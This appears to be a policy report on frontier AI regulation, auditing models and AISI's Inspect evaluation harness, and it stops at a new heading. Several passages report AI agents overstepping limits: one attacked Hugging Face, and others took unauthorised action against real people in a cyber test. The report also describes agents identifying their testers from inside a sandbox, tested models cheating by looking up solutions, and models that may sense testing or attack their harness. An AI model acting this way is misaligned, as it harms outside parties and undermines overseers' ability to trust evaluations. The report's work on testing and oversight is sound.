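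The United States has no equivalent federal law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The framework would have to cover catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It would also have to cover risks from internal use, including a model that evades oversight. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

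The draft would also require these developers to hire independent verification organisations, which CAISI would license. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the audits would take place twice a year, and the draft would shield the auditors from liability.

Much of the opposition concerned a clause that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, said the draft would turn the current minimum set by the states into a federal maximum.

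In July the same sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed as part of the earlier framework. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and adds duties as developers get larger. Large developers would publish frameworks, and only the very largest would have to hire licensed verifiers. BillTrack50 adds that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports.

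The bill leaves the choice of tests to the developers and their verifiers. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this one of the bill's strengths because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Amodei proposed a tougher mandate in November 2026. It has five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the developer with access much like an employee's, limits on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He would also let government block risky training, and suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, but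 Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside the company.

In his plan, Amodei accepts that developers can't be the only judges of their own work. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes Amodei's essay as a warning against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

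### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The main objection to mandates is that firms end up assessing their own work. The best-known failure comes from aircraft certification, even though it is among the most closely supervised fields that Stein and colleagues compared.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but a faulty reading from a single sensor could still trigger it. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

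An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess it independently. The House transportation committee's 2020 investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had not passed on safety concerns. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

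These findings are a strong argument against letting a firm judge its own product, but a weaker one against requiring it to build the safety features. FAA officials didn't understand the flight software well enough to challenge Boeing's account of it, but hardly anyone thinks they should have written it themselves.

Congress reached roughly that conclusion in December 2020. It passed a law that kept delegation but limited it for critical design features, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and set penalties for pressuring employees who do the FAA's work.

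California and New York give AI developers more freedom than Boeing had. Developers can write their own tests, run them and judge the results, and they don't need a certificate before releasing a model.

### Audits, access and penalties

Supporters of mandates answer that the law can separate building a tool from judging it by requiring outside audits, as Illinois already does and both federal proposals would. But Coglianese and Lazer warn that an auditor the developer chooses and pays may be lenient. Both proposals would license auditors to reduce that risk.

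Access rights address the problem the FAA had. A regulator that can demand documents, run its own tests on the model or place people inside the company doesn't have to rely on what the developer chooses to share. The AI Office's experience suggests that this matters, since it found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient.

Penalties have to be large enough to make breaking the rules unprofitable. For example, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly sales could gain $30 million by skipping a test that would delay its launch. If the regulator catches one such case in ten, the fine has to exceed $300 million for skipping the test to lose money on average. The EU's maximum of 3% of sales would be $600 million, which is enough. The Great American AI Act's fine of $1 million a day would take 300 days to reach $300 million. California's maximum of $1 million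 per violation is far too small, although a public scandal might cost the developer much more than the fine.

Better access reduces the fine needed. If protected whistleblowers and evaluators inside the company raised the chance of detection to one in two, a fine of just over $60 million would be enough.

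## The case for paying or licensing independent builders

A third option is for outside organisations, rather than developers or the civil service, to compete to write and run the tests. The government decides how much danger is acceptable and checks the quality of their work.

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, make the fullest argument for this approach. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments can't turn a broad aim such as "safe AI" into technical requirements quickly enough, and that the companies that could do so don't answer to voters. They would split the work so that voters control the goal and engineers choose the method.

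Supporters of independent builders argue that recruiting top engineers wouldn't be enough, because a ministry would give them little reward for inventing new methods and little support while they tried. Private builders can raise capital and test rival methods at the same time. A government can also drop a private builder that does poor work more easily than it can drop its own institute.

### What design contests achieved

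Cryptography offers a precedent. In 1997 NIST wanted a new standard cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. Computers had become fast enough to find the old standard's key by trying every possibility, and many cryptographers distrusted the design because the NSA had helped with it. NIST published its requirements and invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher, instead of designing the replacement itself.

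In 1998, NIST accepted 15 candidates for a new encryption standard. The entrants and other cryptographers then attacked the designs in public, and NIST cut the field to five. In October 2000 it chose the design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. That design became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) a year later and now protects much of the world's internet traffic. NIST paid for none of the designs, and rival entrants did much of the checking for free because they wanted to win.

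A later NIST contest sought digital signatures that could withstand a quantum computer. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two years of expert review by July 2026. That month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had taken 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). HAWK was not yet in use, so no one had to replace it.

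AI tests are harder to develop through a contest than ciphers are. A cipher's design can be public because its security depends on the key, but test questions often have to stay private. A contest would therefore suit a harness or a scoring method better than the questions themselves. The AES contest also took four years, and a test of AI models could be out of date in far less time.

### Grants and bounties

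The simplest ways for a government to pay outsiders are grants and bounties, which need no new law. It can give a team a grant to work on a problem, accepting that the team may fail, or it can describe what it wants and pay a bounty to those who deliver it.

The UK has funded independent builders and offered to license their work. In March 2025 the government opened a £5 million fund under AISI for outside researchers working on problems such as AI misuse. Earlier, the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, had offered a bounty for tests of the risks from autonomous systems. It had also offered to license agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, because a model with poor scaffolding may look less capable than it is. Applicants first submitted an idea, and the institute promised to pay successful applicants. It extended the deadline after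 receiving more interest than expected.

A bounty moves the risk of failure from taxpayers to builders, who may spend weeks on a test and earn nothing. It also pays only for writing the test. Someone must still get access to the model and run the test on it, and a bounty doesn't require the developer to cooperate.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark would create that duty. They first set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and have since worked through how it might apply to biological weapons. The tool in their example is red teaming, which means attacking a model to find ways around its safeguards:

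1. The government announces when it will license red-teaming companies, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one.
2. It appoints an expert group, which sets a broad condition for a licence. The company's work must justify high confidence that even the best available attacks could not get the model to help terrorists make certain toxins.
3. Companies apply with their own methods, and the group licenses several of them.
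4. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it and can later switch to another.
5. The group keeps re-examining the companies. It makes the condition more specific as it learns, and can suspend or revoke a licence.

These companies would do more than audit, since the government could authorise them to impose requirements on their clients and collect fines. Hadfield and Clark want them to compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the licence would fix the level of safety their clients must meet.

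This works best where the government can measure the result. A regulator of self-driving cars can measure an accident rate within months, but biological attacks are so rare that a period without one is weak evidence of safety. A careless red-teaming company that let through one attack every fifty years on average would still have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one. The expert group would have to judge whether to trust the company's tests, which takes far more skill than counting accidents.

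### Accredited verifiers and California's SB 813

Fathom, an organisation led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a version that relies less on compulsion. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, propose that government define the outcomes it wants on dangers such as biological risk. Several "independent verification organisations" would then compete for licences to check each outcome, and would design and run the tests themselves. Developers would have reasons to volunteer for verification, such as cheaper insurance or access to government contracts. A bill in Ohio would add a legal incentive by having courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing it proved otherwise.

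Fathom also sponsored California's Senate Bill 813, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version contained a similar presumption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described the effect as civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. Legislators later dropped both the presumption and a plan for a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce had criticised the commission plan, arguing that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI.

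The narrowed bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for removing them. Applicants must explain which benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reported.

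California adopted the accreditation but left out most of the rest of Fathom's model. The law doesn't set a safety result for models to reach, and it gives developers much less reason to volunteer than the early version did.

Illinois will instead require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must be competent in the safety of frontier models, but its job is to check whether the developer has complied with the law, which it could do without writing any tests of the models.

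### Federal research centres

The United States already has federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres are private organisations that do technical work for the government and have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposed using these centres to assess frontier models' cyber abilities.

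The proposal would amend the June 2026 executive order on classified cyber tests, under which the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Defense Department would designate suitable centres as assessors, which would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies. Federal officials would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for government use.

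The centres' agreements with their government sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They also already exist, so governments wouldn't have to wait for a market to form. But they are less independent of the state than of the companies. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sponsors one of the four centres that the Federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. That centre would be checking its own sponsor's work. Using these centres also gives up most of the competition that makes outside builders attractive.

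### When the developer supplies the money and the model

Evaluators outside government often depend on the companies they test. METR, for example, gets computing credits and early access to models from the developers it works with, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. It also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Sen. Jerry McNerney's website.

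None of this means that METR softened its findings, but a developer that dislikes a report can offer less access next time without objecting to the report. Hatheway points out that groups with no relationship to a developer often can't get full access.

Funding is the easier problem to fix. $400,000 is 0.08% of yearly revenue for a developer at the Illinois law's $500 million threshold. A levy on all large developers could raise that sum, and a public body could use it to pay the evaluator. Illinois already lets its emergency management agency divide the cost of administering the law among large developers, although each developer still pays its own auditor. The Assembly committee notes that Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators.

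California's law takes a weaker approach. A developer may pay a verifier market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer therefore can't openly pay for a favorable audit, though it can still hire a more agreeable verifier the following year.

Access needs a different remedy. A public body could get access from developers, through a contract or a legal power, and pass it on to evaluators it has approved. CAISI might be able to do this, since it has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But those agreements are voluntary, so a developer could refuse to extend its agreement to an evaluator it disliked.

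### Competing to be lenient

Hadfield and Clark admit that a private regulator might win clients by helping them cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis. They hope that licensed companies would report rivals that cut corners, and that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 AI companies.

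So few companies develop frontier AI that a private regulator would depend heavily on each client. If three regulators shared six frontier developers equally, losing one would cost a regulator half its business, compared with 1% if ten regulators shared 1,000 clients equally. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that competition among regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI. They suggest that private regulators could get licences in many countries, which would help in a field such as facial recognition, where many companies sell products. It would help much less with frontier models, because the same few developers would be the clients everywhere.

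If evaluators are assigned to firms at random, they can't win clients by being lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, but the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they inspected cut their pollution.

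The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of random assignment. It is also easier to re-check a chimney than a judgment about a model. Still, the result suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. This complicates the case for regulatory markets, because Hadfield and Clark rely on developers' freedom to switch private regulators to keep costs down. A government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to evaluators whose results others can replicate.

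### Too few evaluators, and officials who can judge them

Four technology and business associations opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 told California legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", citing missing standards and resources. Their opposition gave them a reason to stress the shortage, but few organisations can test a frontier model in depth. Hadfield and Clark expect that a law requiring AI companies to hire evaluators would attract founders and investors. New evaluators could take years to appear, and they may not stay independent. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets with game theory, raises the possibility that AI companies will buy the evaluators.

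Liability is another obstacle, since one lawsuit over a missed danger could bankrupt a small evaluator. The temporary public cover suggested by Thurnherr and colleagues would make it easier to start one. But it could also make evaluators less careful, a risk illustrated by the rating agencies, which were also protected from liability for their errors. A government could reduce this risk by setting an end date for the cover and excluding reckless work.

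Governments also need expertise to buy tests. NIST could run the AES contest because it employed cryptographers who understood the attacks. Hadfield and Clark accept that a government overseeing private regulators would still need more technical staff and enough money to keep checking results. California's agency has to get part of this expertise from working groups, which by law must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, whose products the verifiers may later assess.

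## State-built AI evaluation software: how it works and who uses it

AISI released Inspect, its free evaluation harness, in May 2024. A shared harness saves money only if enough testers use it, and it makes models easier to compare only if those testers use it in the same way. Inspect has now been in use for more than two years, which gives some evidence on both points.

### One run of Inspect

An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The current manual, AISI's *Inspect*, shows how they fit together in a "capture the flag" test, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a line of text hidden in a computer system:

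1. The tester loads the dataset. Each task contains an instruction for the model, some files and the correct answer, which here is the hidden text.
2. The tester picks a solver, the part that gets an answer out of the model. For a quiz, the solver may just send the question. In this test it tells the model that it is playing capture the flag and gives it tools for running commands and Python programs.
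3. Inspect starts a sandbox and copies the files into it. The model asks to run a command, Inspect runs it there and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command.
4. This continues until the model submits the right answer, uses up its three attempts or reaches a limit of 30 messages.
5. The scorer passes the model if its answer contains the hidden text.
6. Inspect saves a log of the whole exchange, which the tester can read in a viewer.

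Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the model's code never runs alongside the software testing the model. This protection is incomplete, and AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* warns that a future model might try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

Many answers can't be scored by matching text because they can be worded correctly in different ways. For a question such as how to store passwords safely, Inspect can have a model grade the answer. By default, the model being tested grades its own answers, but the tester can choose a different grader. Self-grading may be harmless in a trial run, but a regulator would want to change the default.

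### What a score of 65% means

Suppose a model passes 130 of 200 tasks, a score of 65%. Those 200 tasks are only a sample of the ones the tester could have written, and another 200 would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error estimates how large such differences usually are. For a pass-or-fail test with score p and n tasks, it is:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.034

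The standard error is therefore about 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the score, from 58% to 72%. If a second model passes 136 tasks, or 68%, the tester can't conclude from the two totals that that model is better. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

The formula treats the tasks as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if 50 of them are variations on one puzzle. The standard error also leaves out the effect of the tester's choices, which can be much larger than 3.4 points.

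### How the settings change the score

Suppose the model had only one attempt at each task, and that with each further attempt it would solve a fifth of the tasks it had still not passed. It would solve 14 of the 70 failed tasks on a second attempt and about 11 of the remaining 56 on a third. It would then pass 155 tasks, or 77.5%, so the same model would score 12.5 points higher on the same test.

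In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used Inspect to study how test settings affect models' scores. Letting models submit more than one answer raised the average score on all five benchmarks where the researchers measured it. The gain ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

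On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model answer repeatedly raised its score by 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Which setup is more realistic depends on the danger being tested, because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, whereas a novice growing a pathogen may not.

The tester also has to decide how much computing the model may use. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published tests normally allow with much larger ones:

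| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
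| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Still, the differences between benchmarks are large enough that a tester can't apply one standard correction to every low-budget score.

Newer models also tend to make better use of a large token budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded at least 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person up to roughly 2 hours. The limit rose to 14 hours with 50 million tokens.

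The token budget used in testing could decide whether a model is legal to release. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a law set the limit at 20%, the developer could make the same model pass or fail by changing the token budget. An attacker could afford the larger budget, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and none cost more than $60.

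The wording of the prompt causes the same problem. Ai2, a nonprofit AI laboratory in Seattle, found that researchers were testing the same models on the same benchmarks with different prompt formats, and that their claims about which model was best often couldn't be reproduced. In 2024 it published an open standard that specifies which formats to use.

Two testers using Inspect can therefore get very different scores for the same model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results across a range of budgets, publish their other settings and compare models only at the same budget. A government could require these practices without writing any software. A shared harness still helps because it removes smaller differences, such as how each tester's code handles a badly formatted answer.

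### The tools AISI added

Inspect began as a way to write and run tests. In November 2024 AISI launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests for it, with the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described dozens of tests on subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. The collection had grown to more than 70 tests by July 2025, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and now has more than 200.

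The sandboxing toolkit followed in August 2025 and offers three kinds of isolation. Docker containers are the easiest to set up, Kubernetes can run larger and more complicated environments, and Proxmox gives high-risk tests full virtual machines. A protocol helps testers decide how tightly to restrict a model's tools and its access to the host computer and the network.

Good sandboxing software doesn't guarantee containment. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organisation testing it and one of the operators. Three months later, agents in an AISI cyber test took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

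Other tools help testers check whether a score is genuine. A model may pass a hacking test by looking up the solution online, and AISI said in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability. The evidence is in the logs, but there are far too many for people to read.

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI describes a system it built on top of Inspect to detect cheating by tested models. Several reviewer models read each log, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence that the tested model cheated from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of 5 or more.

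AISI's Scout does similar work for a wider range of problems. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, the tool can look for refusals, faulty test environments and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Testers can check its accuracy against logs that people have labelled. Scout also reads logs from several other programs, so testers can use it without Inspect. In October 2026 AISI added Transect, which helps people follow what an agent did, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the log.

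Larger budgets make testing more expensive, and AISI built optstop to reduce the cost. Testers usually repeat every task a fixed number of times, even when the answer is clear after a few runs. With optstop, they stop once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requires more data when a model almost never succeeds, because a single success at something dangerous may be the most important result of the test.

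*Knowing When to Stop* reports that optstop removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs in a typical test of 200 tasks with ten runs each. That would leave between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 runs and, at $10 a run, cut the bill from $20,000 to between $600 and $8,600. But AISI's *Optimal stopping* says the trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics and writing tests, so the saving on long cyber tasks could be quite different. It would also be smaller for a tester who had planned fewer runs.

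In June 2026 AISI published its Engineering Playbook, which covers the systems a testing team needs around the harness. These include secure places to run untrusted code, a way to record and pay for calls to AI companies' models, and enough computing power to host the largest downloadable models. AISI says most serious testing teams build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. The playbook links to AISI's code where it has been released.

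### Who maintains the code

AISI released Inspect under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Allaire (2024) said in *Case study* that the institute chose open source to build trust and encourage others to take part.

Some of the people who maintain Inspect now work outside the government. J.J. Allaire created it as an engineer at AISI and has since founded Meridian Labs. The manual now lists AISI and Meridian Labs as joint developers. Meridian also developed many of the add-ons listed in AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, including Scout and the tool that connects Inspect to coding agents such as Claude Code.

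A different organisation, the London nonprofit Generality Labs, maintains Inspect Evals, according to the package's information page, AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The project now accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault and upload the logs that show it, or keep a test on their own site and add it to a public register. This limits how much outside code the maintainers must check, but it also means the register can list tests they don't maintain.

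Keeping a harness working takes constant effort, because AI companies keep changing their models and how software connects to them. The release history in AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists more than 200 versions between April 2024 and September 2026, including ten in August 2026. If AISI lost its budget, the licence would let others continue developing the code, but they would have to find the engineers and the money.

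### Other governments' tools

When the UK's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, the government called it the first AI safety testing platform led by a state-backed body to be released for wider use (*AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*, 2024). Whether it was the first depends on what counts as safety testing, since Singapore had made AI Verify open source a year earlier.

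| Tool | Public body behind it | What it mainly tests | Open-source release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Whether models that classify or predict are fair, robust and explainable, along with a checklist of company practices | June 2023 |
| Project Moonshot | The AI Verify Foundation, which the same authority set up | Language models and products built on them, using benchmarks and red teaming | May 2024 |
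| Dioptra | NIST | How much an attack on a model or its training data harms the model's performance | 2022, with a new version in July 2024 |
| Inspect | AISI | What advanced models and agents can do | May 2024 |

These tools are for different users. A bank could use AI Verify to check whether its loan approval model treats two groups of applicants differently. A company could use Moonshot to test its customer service chatbot before launch. An engineer could use Dioptra to find out how often small changes to a picture fool an image classifier. AISI uses Inspect for tests that these jobs don't require, such as having a model spend hours trying to break into a simulated company network.

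China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes OpenCompass, which tests language models on many benchmarks. The European Commission, by contrast, is paying contractors for tests that only it will control.

Of the Singaporean and American tools, Moonshot is the most similar to Inspect, and the two came out in the same month. The main difference is that Moonshot is meant for companies that use language models in their products, while AISI wrote Inspect for its own testing of the most advanced models. Counting users would be a poor way to compare them, because a few dozen organisations could be most of the potential users of a tool for frontier evaluators, while a tool for every business with a chatbot would need thousands to reach a similar share.

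### Who uses Inspect

Many people have taken an interest in Inspect. In August 2025, its page on the code-sharing website GitHub had 1,281 stars (bookmarks) and 286 forks (copies that someone can edit), according to Ecosyste.ms' *Inspect*. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to the main program, which is better evidence of interest because contributing takes work.

Download counts are hard to interpret. Automated systems often download a package again each time they run, so one busy team can produce thousands of downloads. Someone may also install the software, try the first example and never open it again.

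Named organisations that rely on Inspect are stronger evidence:

- **Apollo Research**, a British evaluator, gave up its own harness after a three-month trial of Inspect. It cited "features which would take us months to build ourselves", and now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect.
- **METR** calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations. It has built its own testing platform on top of it and contributes code.
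- **CAISI** uses Inspect to run its evaluations, as it said in December 2025. AISI also helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandboxing plugins.

AISI says other government institutions have adopted Inspect too, but doesn't name them.

The evidence that developers use Inspect is weaker. None of the users AISI named in June 2026 was a frontier developer. In an earlier version of its list of extensions, AISI credited Anthropic with Petri, a tool for testing how models behave in invented scenarios, and the chip company Groq with OpenBench, a set of standard benchmarks. So at least one frontier developer has written safety software that works with Inspect, but this doesn't establish that any of them use Inspect to decide whether a model is safe to release.

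Inspect can most clearly affect release decisions through AISI, which uses it for many of its evaluations and tests some models before release. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before OpenAI released the model. This shows that a state tester can change a product before launch, but it's unclear how much Inspect contributed, because finding ways around a model's safeguards also takes skilled attackers and early access.

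The users in the earlier invented cost example were developers. Inspect's known users are mostly testers, but the same calculation applies. If AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo each needed a harness at those prices, four separate ones would cost $36 million over five years and a shared one $22 million. Inspect could therefore be worth the money even if no developer used it, although much of the benefit would go to organisations outside Britain.

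### Why Inspect spread

AISI had to use Inspect for its own work, so it had a strong reason to fix faults and keep up with new models. Inspect also handles a part of testing that organisations have little reason to keep private. Apollo's reputation, for example, depends on its findings about models, and it loses nothing by sharing a sandbox with METR.

Inspect is also easy to extend. It works with more than 20 model providers, and outsiders can add a new kind of sandbox or scorer without changing the main program. The Vector Institute, Hugging Face and the safety group Redwood Research have all written add-ons, which give other testers more reason to choose Inspect. Allaire's background probably also helped, since he had already worked on RStudio, a popular program for statisticians, and knew how to run an open-source project.

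The US government's CAISI is part of NIST, which wrote Dioptra, but it runs its evaluations on Britain's Inspect. The simplest explanation is that Dioptra was designed for a different problem. When NIST began work on it, researchers worried mainly about attacks that make a model misclassify things, whereas CAISI now has to test agents that write code and use tools. AI Verify's original tests were also for models that classify and predict. Even a good government tool can become outdated as the technology changes, but the government can then adopt another country's tool, if its licence is permissive, instead of starting again.

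### Whether the harness is the easy part

A critic could still argue that governments have given away the least valuable part of testing. A harness is useless without good test questions, and the best ones for dangerous abilities are often secret. CEPA credits AISI with publishing its methods and findings on Inspect instead of keeping them proprietary. But the cyber tests in the institute's study of token budgets were private, and they are not among the more than 200 public evaluations that come with Inspect.

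Inspect also doesn't give anyone access to a model. Without an agreement with the developer, a tester can use it only on models that are already on sale or free to download. AISI can test unreleased models because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have agreed to share them. It has no power to make a developer share a model or act on the results.

The software is harder to build than the objection suggests, though the objection is mostly right about what is scarce. Even Apollo, which specializes in testing AI, expected to need months to match some of Inspect's features. Weak sandboxes have let agents reach outside systems, and a poorly chosen token budget can make a dangerous model look harmless. A shared harness lets each new evaluator spend less time on these problems and more on writing tests.

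Having Inspect doesn't give an evaluator the developer's permission to test a model. Anyone could download Inspect in April 2026, when AISI tested Claude Mythos, but according to CEPA, AISI was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety.

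## Optional government software outside AI: what was used and what was abandoned

Inspect is optional, as were many older government tools. Some of those tools now run on billions of devices, while others attracted almost no users. The eight cases below can show what helped or hurt each tool, but they can't show how often optional government tools succeed, because they are a selection of well-known successes and failures.

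| Tool | Who wrote it | What it competed with | Uptake | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux, which limits what each program on a computer can do | The NSA, later joined by outside developers | Simpler security add-ons, or none | Part of Linux since 2003 and of Android since 2013 | Still in use |
| NIST's face-recognition tests | NIST | Vendors' own claims about accuracy | 189 algorithms from 99 developers in one 2019 study | Still running |
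| GOV.UK Notify, which sends messages for public bodies | The UK's Government Digital Service | Commercial messaging contracts | Thousands of public services | Still running |
| GOV.UK Verify, which proved people's identity online | The same office, with private companies doing the checks | Departments' other log-in systems | 3.6 million people by February 2019, against a target of 25 million by 2020 | Closed in 2023 |
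| The first NHS COVID-19 app | The health service's technology unit and contractors | Apple and Google's contact-tracing system | A trial on the Isle of Wight | Dropped in June 2020 |
| NetAlert's internet filters | Commercial suppliers, paid by the Australian government | Filters that families could buy, or none | About 29,000 in use in early 2008 | Closed at the end of 2008 |
| A detector for Islamic State videos | ASI Data Science, for the UK Home Office | Platforms' own moderators and software | Mainly the police | Police were still using it in 2022 |
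| Direct File, for filing US tax returns | The US tax agency | Commercial software and the industry's Free File programme | 296,531 returns in 2025 | Suspended in October 2025 |

### How the NSA's code got into Android

SELinux adds stricter access rules to Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Normally a program can do whatever the person running it can do, so a hacker who takes over a program running with an administrator's powers can read every file on the machine. Under SELinux, a policy lists the files and connections each program may use, and the system blocks everything else.

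The NSA published the code for SELinux in December 2000 under the same licence as Linux. The next year Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux project, declined to build the NSA's design into Linux and asked for a general interface that rival security add-ons could use too. The NSA's engineers helped write that interface, and SELinux became part of the standard version of Linux in 2003. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, soon switched it on for its customers. Google started adding it to Android in 2013.

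Hardly any of the people who rely on SELinux chose it themselves. A few companies chose it for them, and those companies had engineers who could read the code before trusting it. Being able to check the code mattered a great deal because the software came from the NSA, especially after the 2013 leaks about the agency's surveillance.

SELinux was open source but hard to use. Many administrators turned it off because it blocked programs they needed, and Ubuntu, another popular version of Linux, adopted a simpler rival called AppArmor.

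### Why vendors let NIST test them

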